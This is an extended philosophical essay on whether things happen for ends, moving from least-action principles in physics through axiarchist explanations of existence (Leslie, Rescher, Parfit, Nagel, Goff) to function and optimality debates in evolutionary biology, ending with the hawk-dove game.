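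For everyday objects, *S* is enormous compared with *ħ*, so a slight change of path usually turns the arrow round many times. The arrows of neighbouring paths then point in all directions and cancel out. Near the path of stationary action, however, *S* hardly changes, so the arrows point almost the same way and add up. For the one-kilogram ball, raising or lowering the top of the flight by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton turns the arrow by a radian, so the ball appears to follow a single path. The action need not be least, because the arrows line up wherever *S* is stationary, including at a maximum.

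Feynman asked how light could find the quickest path, and whether it smells the nearby paths to check them. If every path contributes, light does not need to find the quickest one. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem concluded in 2018 that this explanation "completely defeats the teleological interpretation" of least action.

Glick thinks this conclusion is premature. The derivation is exact only in the limit where *ħ* goes to zero, and *ħ* is not actually zero. Showing that two theories agree in the everyday world does not settle which explains the other. Even if quantum theory is more basic, a derived principle may still describe a real dependence. He also doubts that adding up paths gives a causal explanation. Ripples on a pond interfere because the water moves, but Feynman's paths run through an abstract space of possible arrangements, and Feynman seems to have treated them as a calculating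 device.

Glick is right that the arrows are not a mechanism like Huygens' waves, but we don't need a mechanism to show that light has no goal. In Feynman's calculation, the stationary path's arrow is the same length as every other path's. The path stands out only because the arrows of neighbouring paths point in nearly the same direction as its own. This leaves nothing for a preference to explain, whatever the paths really are.

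Glick does not believe in a goal either. A stationary value can be a maximum, so he sees no obvious sense in which the path is best. The end point is just one of the premises of the calculation. He finds a clearer sense in which light takes the optimal path under Fermat's principle, though the concave mirror shows that least time has the same exceptions.

In Glick's view, the principle of least action is a constraint. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Marc Lange, who applied it to conservation laws. Conservation of energy explains why no machine produces energy from nothing, without describing how any particular machine works. It can do so because it would have held even if the forces had been different. Glick argues that least action is similar, since the same scheme works for Newton's mechanics and for Einstein's, which replaced it. The physicist Max Planck ranked least action highest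 among physical laws for that reason. If Glick is right, the principle explains the ball's path without causing it or giving the ball an aim.

This gives the principle more importance than Lagrange did, but the argument is inconclusive because it depends on what would have been true under different laws, which nobody can test directly. Lange himself reports that people have more often regarded least action as a coincidence than as a constraint. The simple form with *T* − *V* also requires forces that conserve energy, so it does not cover a book sliding across a table until friction stops it.

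### Is anything left of Leibniz's final causes?

McDonough argues that philosophers have dismissed Leibniz too quickly. Most no longer require a teleological explanation to involve a mind or a benefit to the thing being explained. Leibniz's explanation of a light ray meets the remaining requirements because it refers to an outcome, and the light would still have taken the most determined path to wherever it went if the mirror or the material had been different.

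The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that by this standard poured water would be acting for an end, since it always settles with a level surface. McDonough replies that Leibniz could accept this, because people found such explanations natural for centuries and Leibniz wanted to extend explanation by ends throughout physics. This is a fair defence of Leibniz's consistency, but it means that calling something teleological no longer distinguishes a bear reaching for honey from water settling level.

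Bennett also imagined a lake in an old volcanic crater, with lilies just above the waterline that would die if submerged and shellfish just below it that would die if exposed. In wet years the lake spreads, more water evaporates from its larger surface, and it stops rising before it reaches the lilies. In dry years it shrinks and loses less water, so the shellfish stay covered. Bennett calls it fraudulent to explain this by saying that the lake protects its wildlife, because evaporation accounts for everything that explanation covers and is just as easy to apply. By the same reasoning, Newton's equations would make explanations by least action fraudulent.

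McDonough answers that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Least action is also often easier to use than Newton's equations, and it brings out a pattern common to many parts of physics. He thinks the story about the lake fails instead because the lake would behave the same way if all the lilies and shellfish were dead. A hanging chain passes this test, because if we replace some of its links with heavier ones, it takes a new shape in which its weight again hangs as low as possible.

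But the chain, like the pendulum with the bomb, would hang in the same shape even if doing so caused a disaster. McDonough can accept this, because the teleology he finds in Leibniz's optics does not require the outcome to be good for the light or the chain. Leibniz would have added that God took the disaster into account when he chose the law, much as Socrates expected Mind to consider what was best when it placed the earth.

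## Whether goodness can bring things about by itself

Socrates hoped to learn that the earth is where it is because that is the best place for it, and he assumed that a Mind had put it there. Some later philosophers also explain things by their goodness, but without a Mind. They hold that the universe exists because it is good that it should, and that this goodness explains its existence without anyone having to recognise it or act on it.

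### Leibniz's choosing God

Leibniz kept the idea that a Mind brings about what is best. On his account, God surveyed infinitely many possible worlds, each a complete history of everything that would happen in it, and only one could exist. God's wisdom showed him which was best, his goodness made him choose it, and his power made it real. Socrates had needed a Mind that is never wrong about what is best and that nothing obstructs. Leibniz's God meets both conditions, so if another world had been better, God would have created that one.

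Leibniz thought that the best world combined the greatest variety with the simplest laws. He thought it could contain suffering, since taking any evil out of it would make the whole worse.

Leibniz came close to leaving out the chooser in *On the Ultimate Origination of Things*, a short Latin work on why there is something rather than nothing. Nicholas Rescher (1984) says in *On Explaining Existence* that this question occupied Leibniz on many occasions. In the Latin work, Leibniz writes that possible things strive to exist in proportion to their perfection, and that the most perfect combination comes to exist. But he also held that possible things are real only as ideas in God's mind, so the outcome still depends on God.

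One could go further and say that God himself exists because his existence is good. But Derek Parfit (1998) points out in *Why anything?* that if goodness is enough to account for God, it could account for the universe directly, so God is no longer needed as a creator. Parfit states the resulting view in three claims: it would be best if reality were a certain way, reality is that way, and the first fact explains the second. This view is usually called axiarchism, meaning rule by value.

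By removing God, this argument removes the part of Leibniz's explanation that connects the world's being best with its existing. Leibniz's God knows which world is best and acts on that knowledge, much as Anna puts the kettle on because she thinks tea would be nice. Without him, the claim that the world exists because it is best leaves the "because" unexplained.

### A requirement with nobody to obey it

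The Canadian philosopher John Leslie has defended axiarchism for more than fifty years. He told Kirk Lougheed, in *An interview with John Leslie* (2025), that he had the idea before university and later found, to his disgust, that Plato seemed to have had it already. The name "axiarchism" came from his Oxford tutor, Ian Crombie.

Leslie (1978), in *Efforts to Explain all Existence*, asks us to imagine that scientists have annihilated everything. He thinks the absence of everything would be unfortunate even with nobody left to mind, and that there would still be a need for a good universe. Because such a need does not depend on anything existing, it could explain why things exist without assuming that some already do. Leslie suggests that a strong enough need might bring things into existence by itself. He does not claim that this follows from the meaning of "need". A bachelor may be a poet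 even though being a bachelor does not make him one, and in the same way an ethical requirement may have creative power even though being ethical does not guarantee it.

Leslie says there would be no mechanism. The requirement is either enough to explain why a thing exists or it isn't, and every chain of explanations has to end somewhere.

Leslie is right that a basic law needs no intermediate steps. Newton could say how strongly two bodies attract each other at a given distance, but not how they do it. People accepted his law anyway because it gave the right answers for the moon, the tides and falling stones. But Leslie's principle does badly in the cases we can check. He mentions a starving girl whose need for food is as clear as any need could be, yet she stays hungry until somebody feeds her.

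Leslie's answer is that a requirement takes effect only when no stronger requirement overrules it. The girl may go hungry because it matters more that people should be free to decide whether to help. That could explain some famines, but not why an animal burns to death in a forest with nobody near. There Leslie has to suppose some other requirement, such as the need for a world with regular laws. As long as he can always suppose one, whether a need is met is not evidence for or against his view.

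The atheist philosopher J. L. Mackie devoted a chapter to Leslie's theory in 1982. He called the theory a formidable rival to belief in a benevolent creator and found no contradiction in it. But he did not believe that anything is objectively required. He thought we feel the pressure of other people's demands and mistake it for a property of things.

Leslie replies by comparing two performances of the same Mozart motet. If enjoying it on Monday is good in itself, an exactly similar enjoyment on Friday must be good too. So goodness is present necessarily if it is present at all, and he thinks the same holds for the creative power of ethical needs. He may be right, but it is equally true that if ethical needs create nothing, they necessarily create nothing. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that they have creative power rather than lack it.

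### Value as a constraint

In *Optimalism and Axiological Metaphysics*, Rescher (2000) proposes a law of optimality, which holds that whatever possibility is for the best is the one that is actual. On his account, value excludes inferior possibilities rather than producing a universe. Many worlds are logically possible, but none of them is a real possibility if a better one is available. Once all the inferior worlds are excluded, a single world is left, and it is actual because nothing else could be.

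Rescher compares optimalism to the rule of English spelling that allows double letters but not triple ones. The two s's in "passing" do not cause the next letter to be an i. But English has this rule because writers and printers follow it, and anyone who asked why no word has three s's in a row would want to hear about them. The conservation of energy is a better comparison for him, because it rules out perpetual motion machines without acting on any of their parts. If a basic law can work like that, the lack of a mechanism is no objection to optimalism.

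Physicists can measure energy, but Rescher still has to say what his law maximises. He has in mind order, symmetry and economy rather than human comfort, along with laws that lead in time to creatures who can understand nature. Where two such values conflict, he recommends a formula that combines them, as we might judge light bulbs by price divided by hours of use. Buyers know what they want from a bulb, but nobody has a formula for trading symmetry against intelligence. Rescher says that optimalism guarantees there is one, since it is best that there should be. That reply assumes the law it is meant to defend, and so does his reply to the possibility that there is no best world, only better and better ones, like the farmer's pens when he has unlimited fence. Rescher says such a situation can't arise because optimalism excludes it.

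Anyone who explains the world by its goodness risks choosing values to fit the world. Maupertuis picked the quantity that light was supposed to minimise after he knew which way light bends. Similarly, a philosopher who sees that the universe is orderly but full of pain can decide that order is what makes a universe good.

### The argument from coincidence

Parfit did not believe that we live in the best possible universe. But he thought that explaining reality by its goodness made sense, and that other features could take the place of goodness in the explanation. Reality might be as it is because this way is the fullest, with every possible world existing, or because its laws are the most elegant. He calls such a feature a Selector. When the Selector is goodness, he reasons as follows.

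1. Of all the ways that the whole of reality might be, one is the best, and reality is that way.
2. This is not a coincidence.
3. When it is no coincidence that two things are both true, either one of them explains the other or some third truth explains both.
4. This way would have been the best whether or not reality was like that, so the fact that reality is like that cannot explain why it is best.
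5. No third truth explains both.
6. So reality is this way because this way is best.

Parfit defends the second step with an example. A gaoler will shoot a prisoner unless the prisoner draws the longest of a thousand straws, and he draws it. The prisoner should suspect that the gaoler rigged the draw. He would not have the same reason for suspicion if he had won a lottery in which a thousand prisoners competed for one reprieve, because somebody had to win.

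Haim Gaifman, a philosopher at Columbia University, replied to Parfit with a third case. An official goes down an alphabetical list of a thousand prisoners, drawing a straw for each, and stops when he draws the long one. He draws it for the first name. Here too somebody had to win, yet the official has drawn only one straw, the long one, as in the gaoler's case. Gaifman asks why it should make any difference that the official intended to carry on if the straw was short.

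The difference probably lies in what else could explain the result. Gaolers sometimes take pity on a prisoner, and one who did would have arranged exactly this draw, whereas we have no particular reason to think that the official favours the first name on his list. Parfit makes a similar point about numbers of worlds. If exactly 58 worlds existed, he would put it down to chance, even though 58 is the smallest number that is the sum of seven different primes, because being such a sum is not a believable reason for existing. So the second step is only as strong as our prior willingness to believe that goodness can select, which is the point in dispute.

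The fifth step also has a gap. Suppose that a fuller reality is always a better one, and that reality is as full as it could be because fullness is the Selector. Then it is no coincidence that the best reality exists, but its goodness doesn't explain why it exists, since the goodness only follows from the fullness. Anyone who argues that goodness must be the Selector because the best reality would otherwise exist by coincidence has to rule out every other extreme that goes along with being the best.

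### Why should the best rule, and not the worst?

Rescher holds that optimalism explains itself. The best world exists because that is for the best, and this law holds because it is best that it should. But in a footnote he admits that a law on which the worst possible world exists would support itself equally well. Parfit objects more generally that no Selector can settle whether it rules, because it can't settle anything unless it already rules. He concludes that the highest Selector, if there is one, merely happens to be the highest. He thinks this would still be progress, because there are countless ways for reality to be and only a few believable Selectors, so a brute fact about which Selector rules would be less surprising than a brute fact about how reality is.

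Roberts (2014), in *Axiarchism and Selectors*, answers that goodness differs from other special features, such as fullness, because to call a world the best is to say that it ought to exist. To call it the fullest is only to say how much it would contain. Roberts agrees that no rule can put itself into force, and quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth, who said that a ruler cannot gain authority by decreeing that people must obey his decrees. But he argues that justice does not get its authority from anyone, and that once we recognise this authority, there is no further question of why goodness rules.

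However, the authority to require something is not the same as the power to bring it about. Socrates believed that justice required the jurors to acquit him, but they condemned him. Roberts has shown that goodness has a connection with existence that fullness lacks. But on Socrates' view the acquittal had the same connection, because it ought to have existed, and it never happened.

### Suffering, and whose good it is

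All these philosophers admit that evil is the most serious difficulty for their view. Doing without God does not remove the problem, and Nagasawa argues in *Personal Theism vs. A-personal Axiarchism* that it returns in a new version. If the best must exist, every evil has to be part of the best. Philosophy Now's *The Best Possible World But Not For Us* suggests that evolution could have taken a less painful course.

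Rescher answers that goods compete. A car built only for safety would do two miles an hour, and the best car is a compromise, so we should expect even the best possible world to be imperfect in some respects. This shows that the best world might contain some evil, but not that it needs as much as ours has.

Leslie gave a bolder answer in a 2019 paper. He believes that reality consists of infinitely many minds, each knowing infinitely many things worth knowing. In his view, our universe is a pattern within one of these minds, along with countless other universes. It may be far from the best of them, since it only has to be worth including. But this makes the theory almost impossible to test, because we cannot observe the things that are supposed to make reality so good.

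Even if one of these answers succeeds, it gives Socrates only half of what he asked for. He hoped to hear both what is best for each thing and what is good for all in common, as though the two could not conflict. Rescher insists that "best" concerns the condition of the whole, not the interests of any person or species. A family whose house collapsed in an earthquake could learn from him, at most, that a world without earthquakes would be worse overall. His law also couldn't be used to work out whether the earth is flat or round, which was the first thing Socrates wanted to know.

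### A bias towards life

Thomas Nagel makes a more limited claim. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argues that physical processes alone cannot explain the existence of conscious organisms. He also wants to avoid appealing to God, so he proposes that nature has a further tendency that makes some later states much more probable than the laws of physics alone would.

For this he could draw on John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, who had considered what it would be for an end to guide what a thing does. On a law of this kind, a step is more probable if it leads faster towards a certain outcome. Imagine a particle in a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10. It starts on square 5 and stops when it reaches either end. If ordinary physics makes each step equally likely to go either way, the particle ends up on square 10 half the time. Now add a law that gives each step towards square 10 a probability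 of 0.6. The particle's chance of finishing there becomes

1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)⁵) ≈ 0.88

So a modest bias at each step makes the outcome fairly reliable. Each probability depends only on where the particle is now and where square 10 is, so no later event acts on an earlier one.

A steady wind along the corridor could do the same. The two would differ in a room with a wall between the particle and its target. A wind would press the particle against the wall. Under the end-directed law, steps that shorten the remaining route are more likely, so the particle tends to move sideways, or even backwards, to get round. Moving the wall changes which steps are likely. A physicist could list the probabilities for every square and every position of the wall, but could state them all more briefly by saying where the particle tends to go.

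Such a law makes sense, but it does not yet involve goodness. Suppose the particle is a seed, and the room has one exit onto good soil and another onto salt. If the seed tends towards the soil, we can test why by swapping the soil and the salt. A law that favours the better outcome would now send the seed to the other exit. If the seed still heads for the original exit, the law depends on the exit's location and not on the value of what lies beyond it, as with the pendulum and the bomb.

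The law could again be basic, with no hidden steps, but it would be an odd one. Soil is good for a seed, warmth for a lizard and company for a child, and these have nothing physical in common. The law would have to apply to them in the same way because they are alike in value, whereas the known basic laws of physics involve a few quantities such as mass and charge.

Nagel wants value to help explain what nature produces. The philosopher Roger White had objected that an impersonal bias in nature gives us no reason to expect life in particular, since it might favour anything. Nagel replies, in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Mind & Cosmos Quotes*, that not just any outcome could be an end of nature. The bias would probably have to be towards greater value, through the possibilities that higher forms of organisation open up. He calls laws with this bias "biased toward the marvelous". Lott (2014),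 in *Explaining Value*, also reads Nagel as making value the end that explains why living things emerged and evolved.

*Thomas Nagel life is necessary for value* (2021) quotes Nagel as concluding that there is life because life is a necessary condition of value. Aristotle explains in the same way why a saw is made of iron, which is that there could be no saw otherwise. But Aristotle could point to a smith who wanted the saw, and Nagel's explanation has no one in that role.

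Suffering is less of a problem for Nagel than for Leslie or Rescher, because he does not say that the outcome is the best possible or good for each creature. But the nervous systems that make joy possible also make agony possible. Nagel needs some reason to think that the good in conscious life outweighs the bad if nature favours it because of its value. If nature favours it regardless of what it is like to live, then goodness does not explain why conscious life exists.

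### Numbers that permit life

In *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), Philip Goff, a philosopher at Durham University, proposes the Value-Selection Hypothesis. According to Philosophy Now's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose*, the hypothesis is that some of the constants of physics are as they are because they allow a universe that contains things of value.

Goff's essay *Purposeful universe* uses the example of the cosmological constant, which measures the force behind the accelerating expansion of the universe. If it were somewhat larger, matter would have flown apart too fast for stars to form. If it were below zero, the universe would have collapsed at once. Goff puts the odds of getting all such constants right by chance at less than 1 in 10¹³⁶. Any other exact set of values would have been just as improbable, but he thinks this set is special because it allows life, which has objective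 value. He compares this to a lottery won by the partner of the person who runs it.

Figures like this are less decisive than they look, as William Flesch of Brandeis University pointed out in a letter about Parfit's essay. The essay uses odds of one in a billion billion, but the chance that current cosmology is mistaken, however small, is greater than that.

Many physicists prefer to suppose that there are a great many universes with different constants, so a few were bound to permit life. Goff used to agree, but he now compares this reasoning to walking into a casino, seeing a woman win again and again, and concluding that the casino must be full. Other players make it more likely that someone will win, but not that *she* will. The inference is no better if a sniper would have shot us at the door had she been losing.

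Whether the comparison is fair depends on how we came to be watching the winner. If someone had led us blindfolded from room to room until we reached a winner, a full casino would be a good explanation of what we saw. Defenders of many universes think we are in a similar position, because observers appear wherever conditions allow them. Goff thinks that we should ask only why *this* universe permits life, and that other universes don't make that more likely. Philosophers have not settled which view is right.

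Goff accepts that suffering counts against a perfect God. Even if hardship made courage and compassion possible, he says, God would have no right to impose it, just as a doctor may not kill one patient to save five with the organs. So he considers lesser sources of purpose: Nagel's kind of law, a designer of limited power, or a universe that is itself a conscious mind with goals. He prefers the last. But axiarchism was supposed to replace a chooser, and a conscious universe that acts on its goals is another one. Of the three sources, only a law would let goodness set the constants by itself.

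### What could count as evidence

Parfit thought that evidence could bear on these questions. Any universe we observe must permit life, so if there are many universes, we learn little from the fact that ours does. But it need not be very good or have very simple laws. If physicists establish that our laws are simpler than life requires, that would, in his view, be some reason to think that simplicity is a Selector. He found no comparable evidence for goodness, because our universe's mixture of good and bad is about what we should expect if nothing had selected for either.

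Goff's hypothesis could lose support if physicists found a deeper law that fixes the cosmological constant at its actual value. Goff could then ask why that law holds, but his original odds would no longer apply. He should also say how much life we should expect in a universe selected for its goodness, since most of ours is empty space.

Nagel's tendency is the easiest to test, at least in principle. Suppose chemists mix the ingredients of early life ten thousand times, and well-understood physics predicts that about ten of the mixtures will produce molecules that copy themselves. If about ten do, there is no sign of a bias, but if fifty do and other laboratories get the same result, something is missing from the calculation. The chemists would first look for an ordinary cause, such as a mineral in the glassware that speeds up the reaction. Even if they found none, the excess might show only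 a bias towards complicated molecules. To support Nagel's tendency, they would have to compare equally complicated molecules that differ in whether anything good could come of them, and find that only the promising ones form more often than predicted.

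## Natural selection and the benefits of traits

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection allows a benefit to help explain why an animal is as it is. It does so without adding anything to known physics, whereas Nagel's tendency would be an addition if chemists ever found it. Suppose that one vole in a hundred has sharper front teeth than the rest, that voles inherit their mothers' teeth, and that sharp-toothed voles feed better and so leave 10 per cent more surviving young. The ratio of sharp-toothed to blunt-toothed voles then rises by a tenth in every generation. Half the voles have sharp teeth after about 48 generations, and 99 in a hundred after about 96.

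A vole born in the hundredth generation has sharp teeth because it inherited them, but it probably had sharp-toothed ancestors because sharp teeth cut grass well. Its teeth are explained by the biting its ancestors did, since the vole itself has not bitten anything yet. Similarly, the seeing done by earlier eyes comes before the later eyes it helps to explain, so Spinoza's complaint about treating effects as causes does not apply to this kind of explanation. Empedocles' story of well-assembled survivors lacked inheritance, which connects the earlier seeing to the later eyes.

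Factory smoke in nineteenth-century Britain changed which colour was best for a whole species, the peppered moth, and so tested whether a trait changes when its benefit does. Nobody could run this test on Aristotle's elephants. Birds eat the moths they can see against tree bark, and almost all peppered moths used to be pale. As soot blackened the trees, dark moths survived better, and by the end of the century nearly all the moths around Manchester were dark. When cleaner air made the trees pale again, the pale moths came back. The moths' colour took decades to catch up with each change, so in a wood that has just turned black, most moths are still pale because paleness used to be good for them.

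### Wright's two clauses

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright put this pattern into a general analysis of functions that does not mention natural selection. The function of X is Z, he said, when

- (a) X is there because it does Z, and
- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart is there because it pumps blood, and the pumping is a consequence of its being there. The heart also thuds, which tells doctors a lot, but we don't have hearts because they thud. Clause (a) therefore separates a function from a lucky benefit. Clause (b) rules out cases like the oxygen in our blood, which is there because it binds to haemoglobin. The binding isn't the oxygen's function, because it is how the oxygen comes to be carried in the blood and not a result of its being there.

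Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with a less demanding idea of explanation than his predecessors had. Carl Hempel, for example, wanted an argument from which the presence of hearts would follow. Animals need their blood to circulate, but some other pump might have circulated it, so no such argument is available. Wright required only that pumping blood help explain why hearts are there.

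His analysis still attributes functions to too many things. Godfrey-Smith adapts a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The current would wash the small rock away if it were not supporting the larger one. The small rock is therefore there because it holds up the larger one, and holding it up is a consequence of the small rock's being there. This satisfies both clauses, but it would be odd to say that the small rock has a function.

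The usual fix is to require a history of copying. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) proposes that a thing has a function, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier things that did a certain job and it exists partly because they did it. Things that such copies produce can also have functions. The rock in the stream is not a copy of earlier rocks, so it has no function. Philosophers call an effect that explains a trait in this way a selected effect. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its owner's ancestors had hearts that pumped.

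Millikan accepts a strange consequence of this repair. If stray molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would beat but would have no function, because the double has no ancestors. Millikan says that the heart would only look as if it had a function, as fool's gold looks like gold. She is offering a theory of what functions are, as chemists offer a theory of what water is. This gives her a good answer to critics who point out that Harvey knew what the heart was for long before Darwin, since people could also recognise water before they knew any chemistry. The comparison with chemistry works less well for the double, because a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold, but no doctor could find any difference between the double's heart and the original.

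Selection can also favour a trait for different benefits at different times. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feathers may first have spread because they helped in courtship, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they were good for flying. Godfrey-Smith takes a trait's function to be whatever effect has caused selection to maintain it recently, so its present function may differ from the benefit that first made it spread.

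### Parts that help to keep themselves going

On the selected-effect view, we could know a part's function and still not know whether it does anything useful now. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, consider this a serious fault and propose defining functions by how a living thing works now. On their account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation of the whole system, that organisation in turn produces and maintains the part, and the system makes distinct parts that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

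A heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the body alive by circulating blood, the body builds and feeds the heart, and the body also has lungs, kidneys and other parts that do different jobs. A candle flame fails the third condition because, although it keeps itself going by staying hot, vaporising wax and drawing in fresh air, it doesn't build separate parts for these jobs. This account also fits Wright's two clauses. The heart is there because it pumps, since without pumping the animal would die and the heart with it. Some recent work on agency uses the idea to restate Aristotle. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define a final cause as what a component contributes to the continued existence of the organisation that makes the component possible.

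The organisational account explains well why an adult still has a heart. It is less clear how it explains why an embryo grows one, since a heart begins to form before it has pumped anything. Reproductive organs are even harder to explain, because an animal can live without them, as a castrated bull does. Defenders can reply that parents and offspring together form one larger system that maintains itself. But Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez objected in 2016 that the account then goes back to explaining present parts by what earlier ones did, which was Wright's idea.

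The two accounts also use different standards of what is good. In the organisational account, the standard is the upkeep of the system, while in the selection account it is the number of descendants an animal leaves. A salmon that dies after swimming upriver to spawn does well by the selection standard but very badly by the organisational one.

### How long a dung fly should mate

Natural selection would explain more if we could use it to predict traits as well as to explain why useful ones spread. Biologists try to do this with optimality models, which treat an animal as if it were solving a problem like the farmer's. A model needs a set of possible strategies, a currency in which to compare them, and constraints on what the animal can achieve. To compare options as different as feeding and mating, McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, use reproductive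 value as the currency, which measures how much an action adds to an animal's expected contribution of descendants.

The British biologist Geoffrey Parker's study of yellow dung flies is a standard example. Males gather at fresh cowpats, where females come to lay their eggs. A male mates with a female and then guards her while she lays. The longer he mates, the more of an earlier male's sperm he displaces. But each extra minute gains him less than the one before and delays his search for the next female. The strategies are therefore mating times, and the currency is eggs fertilised per minute. Searching and guarding took about 156 minutes for each female.

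Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, give the share of the eggs that the last male fertilises as 1 − *e*^(−*ct*), where *t* is the mating time and *c* is the rate at which he transfers sperm. The product *ct* is about 2.2, which makes the share about 89 per cent. If a typical mating lasts 36 minutes, *c* is about 0.061 per minute, and a male's rate of success is

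*R(t)* = (1 − *e*^(−0.061*t*)) / (156 + *t*)

| Mating time | Share of eggs fertilised | Clutches per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 71% | 0.240 |
| 36 minutes | 89% | 0.278 |
| 42 minutes | 92% | 0.280 |
| 100 minutes | over 99% | 0.234 |

With these rounded figures the best time is about 42 minutes. Parker's own calculation gave 41, and the males he watched averaged about 36.

That is close, but the rate changes very little near its peak. A male who leaves at 36 minutes loses less than 1 per cent of the best possible rate, and any time between 30 and 60 minutes comes within 4 per cent of it. Selection for staying longer would be weak, and it is not very impressive that the flies do nearly as well as they could.

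Differences between males provide a further test of the theory. Larger males transfer sperm faster and mate for less time, so the product *ct* stays about the same and the last male fertilises about 89 per cent of the eggs whatever his size. In the simple model above, this is best only if large males also spend proportionally less time between females. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* (1994) presents another model, which measures success per day and accounts for a male's sperm reserves. It predicts that larger males should mate for longer, the opposite of what Charnov and Parker report.

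A modeller who finds such a mismatch usually concludes that the model has the wrong currency or omits a constraint. For example, mating may use up a male's energy as well as his time, in which case he would do better to leave earlier. This is a reasonable way to learn about flies, but if every failure leads only to another optimality model, no result can count against the assumption that the flies' behaviour is optimal.

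### The corners of St Mark's

That was a large part of the complaint in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four rounded arches, which leave tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, where they meet. Each spandrel contains a mosaic that fits it beautifully, with an evangelist at the top and a man pouring water from a pitcher in the narrow part below. Anyone who puts a dome on four such arches gets these spaces, and the artists made good use of them, though a visitor might think that the architect made the spaces for the mosaics.

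Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the visitor's mistake by dividing an animal into traits and explaining each as the best design for some purpose. If a trait seemed less than ideal, biologists called it a compromise with the demands of other traits, so that the whole animal was still the best available. Gould and Lewontin named this way of thinking after Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's philosopher, who believes that everything is for the best. They offered several other kinds of explanation for traits.

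A trait can be a by-product. A museum in Boston suggested that the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* helped it get up from the ground. Perhaps they did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. If so, their usefulness for getting up does not explain why they were small.

Godfrey-Smith describes a neater case, from the biologist Richard Levins. Fruit flies that develop in the heat end up smaller, apparently as an unavoidable result of their metabolism. Small flies dry out more easily, so being small is good only where the air is humid. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are also the humid ones, and the flies grow to suitable sizes. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, and the same metabolism makes the flies small where they need to be large. The Middle Eastern flies happen to benefit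 from how they grow, but that benefit does not explain why they grow that way.

History and development also limit what selection can produce. Humans are not ideally built for walking upright because much of our body plan evolved in animals that walked on four legs. Chance matters too, since a new mutation with an advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* probability of becoming established. A single mutant vole with the 10 per cent advantage would therefore have about a one in five chance of founding a sharp-toothed population. Where selection is weak or the population is small, slightly harmful genes can even replace better ones.

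Gould and Lewontin's sharpest criticism concerns evidence. David Barash had placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the females laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates, but less each time. Barash argued that a rival threatens a male's paternity only until the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin point out that the males may have recognised the dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after laying. When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. These researchers suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer for eastern bluebirds, and that both results agreed with evolutionary theory.

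### What the defenders replied

Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. In a later interview, *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould said that he and Lewontin were attacking the idea that selection is responsible for every aspect of organisms' form.

The British biologist John Maynard Smith had already answered part of the criticism in 1978. He said that a test of an optimality model tests particular assumptions about what the animal can do and what counts as success, not whether nature optimises. Parker and Maynard Smith made the same defence in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). If a model of dung flies gives the wrong mating time, it has failed, and researchers can learn from the failure which constraint they overlooked. Every such model includes constraints, just as the farmer's problem included the ditch.

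This is a good defence of the method, and Barash would have done better to follow it, because he never wrote down a prediction that his observations of the birds could have contradicted. But on this defence, the success of individual models is not evidence that selection has made most traits optimal, so anyone who believes that general claim has to test it in some other way.

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, proposed such a test, in which biologists build models that include selection but leave out other evolutionary influences, then check whether the predictions are accurate in detail. If these models succeed for most traits, the general claim is probably true, and if they succeed for only a few, it is false. It is hard to decide in advance how accurate a prediction must be to succeed. For example, Parker's prediction of 41 minutes, against an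 observed 36, could count as a success or a failure.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the architectural example itself in 1995. He said that the builders of St Mark's had to put something in the corners under the dome, but that it didn't have to be smooth triangles, because builders knew other ways to fill such a gap. They may have chosen that shape because it would take mosaics well. Dennett is right that a constraint usually leaves some options open, but his point concerns the shape of the spaces. It doesn't show that the corners exist because somebody wanted to display images of the evangelists.

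### Hawks and doves

So far a benefit has meant a benefit to the animal with the trait. But selection depends on which animals leave more descendants, and leaving more need not be good for anyone. Gould and Lewontin mention mites, flies and beetles in which the female reproduces while still a larva, and her young eat her from the inside. Selection favours such fast breeding when a rich food supply will soon run out. Lewontin also imagined a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation would spread, but if there were no more food than before, the extra young would die.

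Conflicts between animals show the problem more exactly. Maynard Smith and George Price introduced game theory to study them in 1973, and most of Maynard Smith's obituaries called such methods his most significant contribution, according to *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005). In the simplest game, two animals of the same species want a resource that would give either of them *V* extra surviving offspring. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury reduces its surviving offspring by *C*. A "dove" threatens but runs away if the other attacks. Let *V* be 2 and *C* be 4.

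Two doves share the resource, or each wins half the time, and average 1. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, so they average −1. If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, the average results are

hawk: −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*

dove: 1 − *p*

In a population of doves, everyone's average payoff is 1. The first hawk to appear gets almost 2, so hawks spread. As they become common, they meet one another more often and do worse, until half the population are hawks (*p* = ½) and both kinds average 0.5. With more hawks than that, doves do better and increase, so the mixture is stable. Selection has halved the average payoff, and it will not restore the all-dove population, because any new hawk would again do better than its neighbours.

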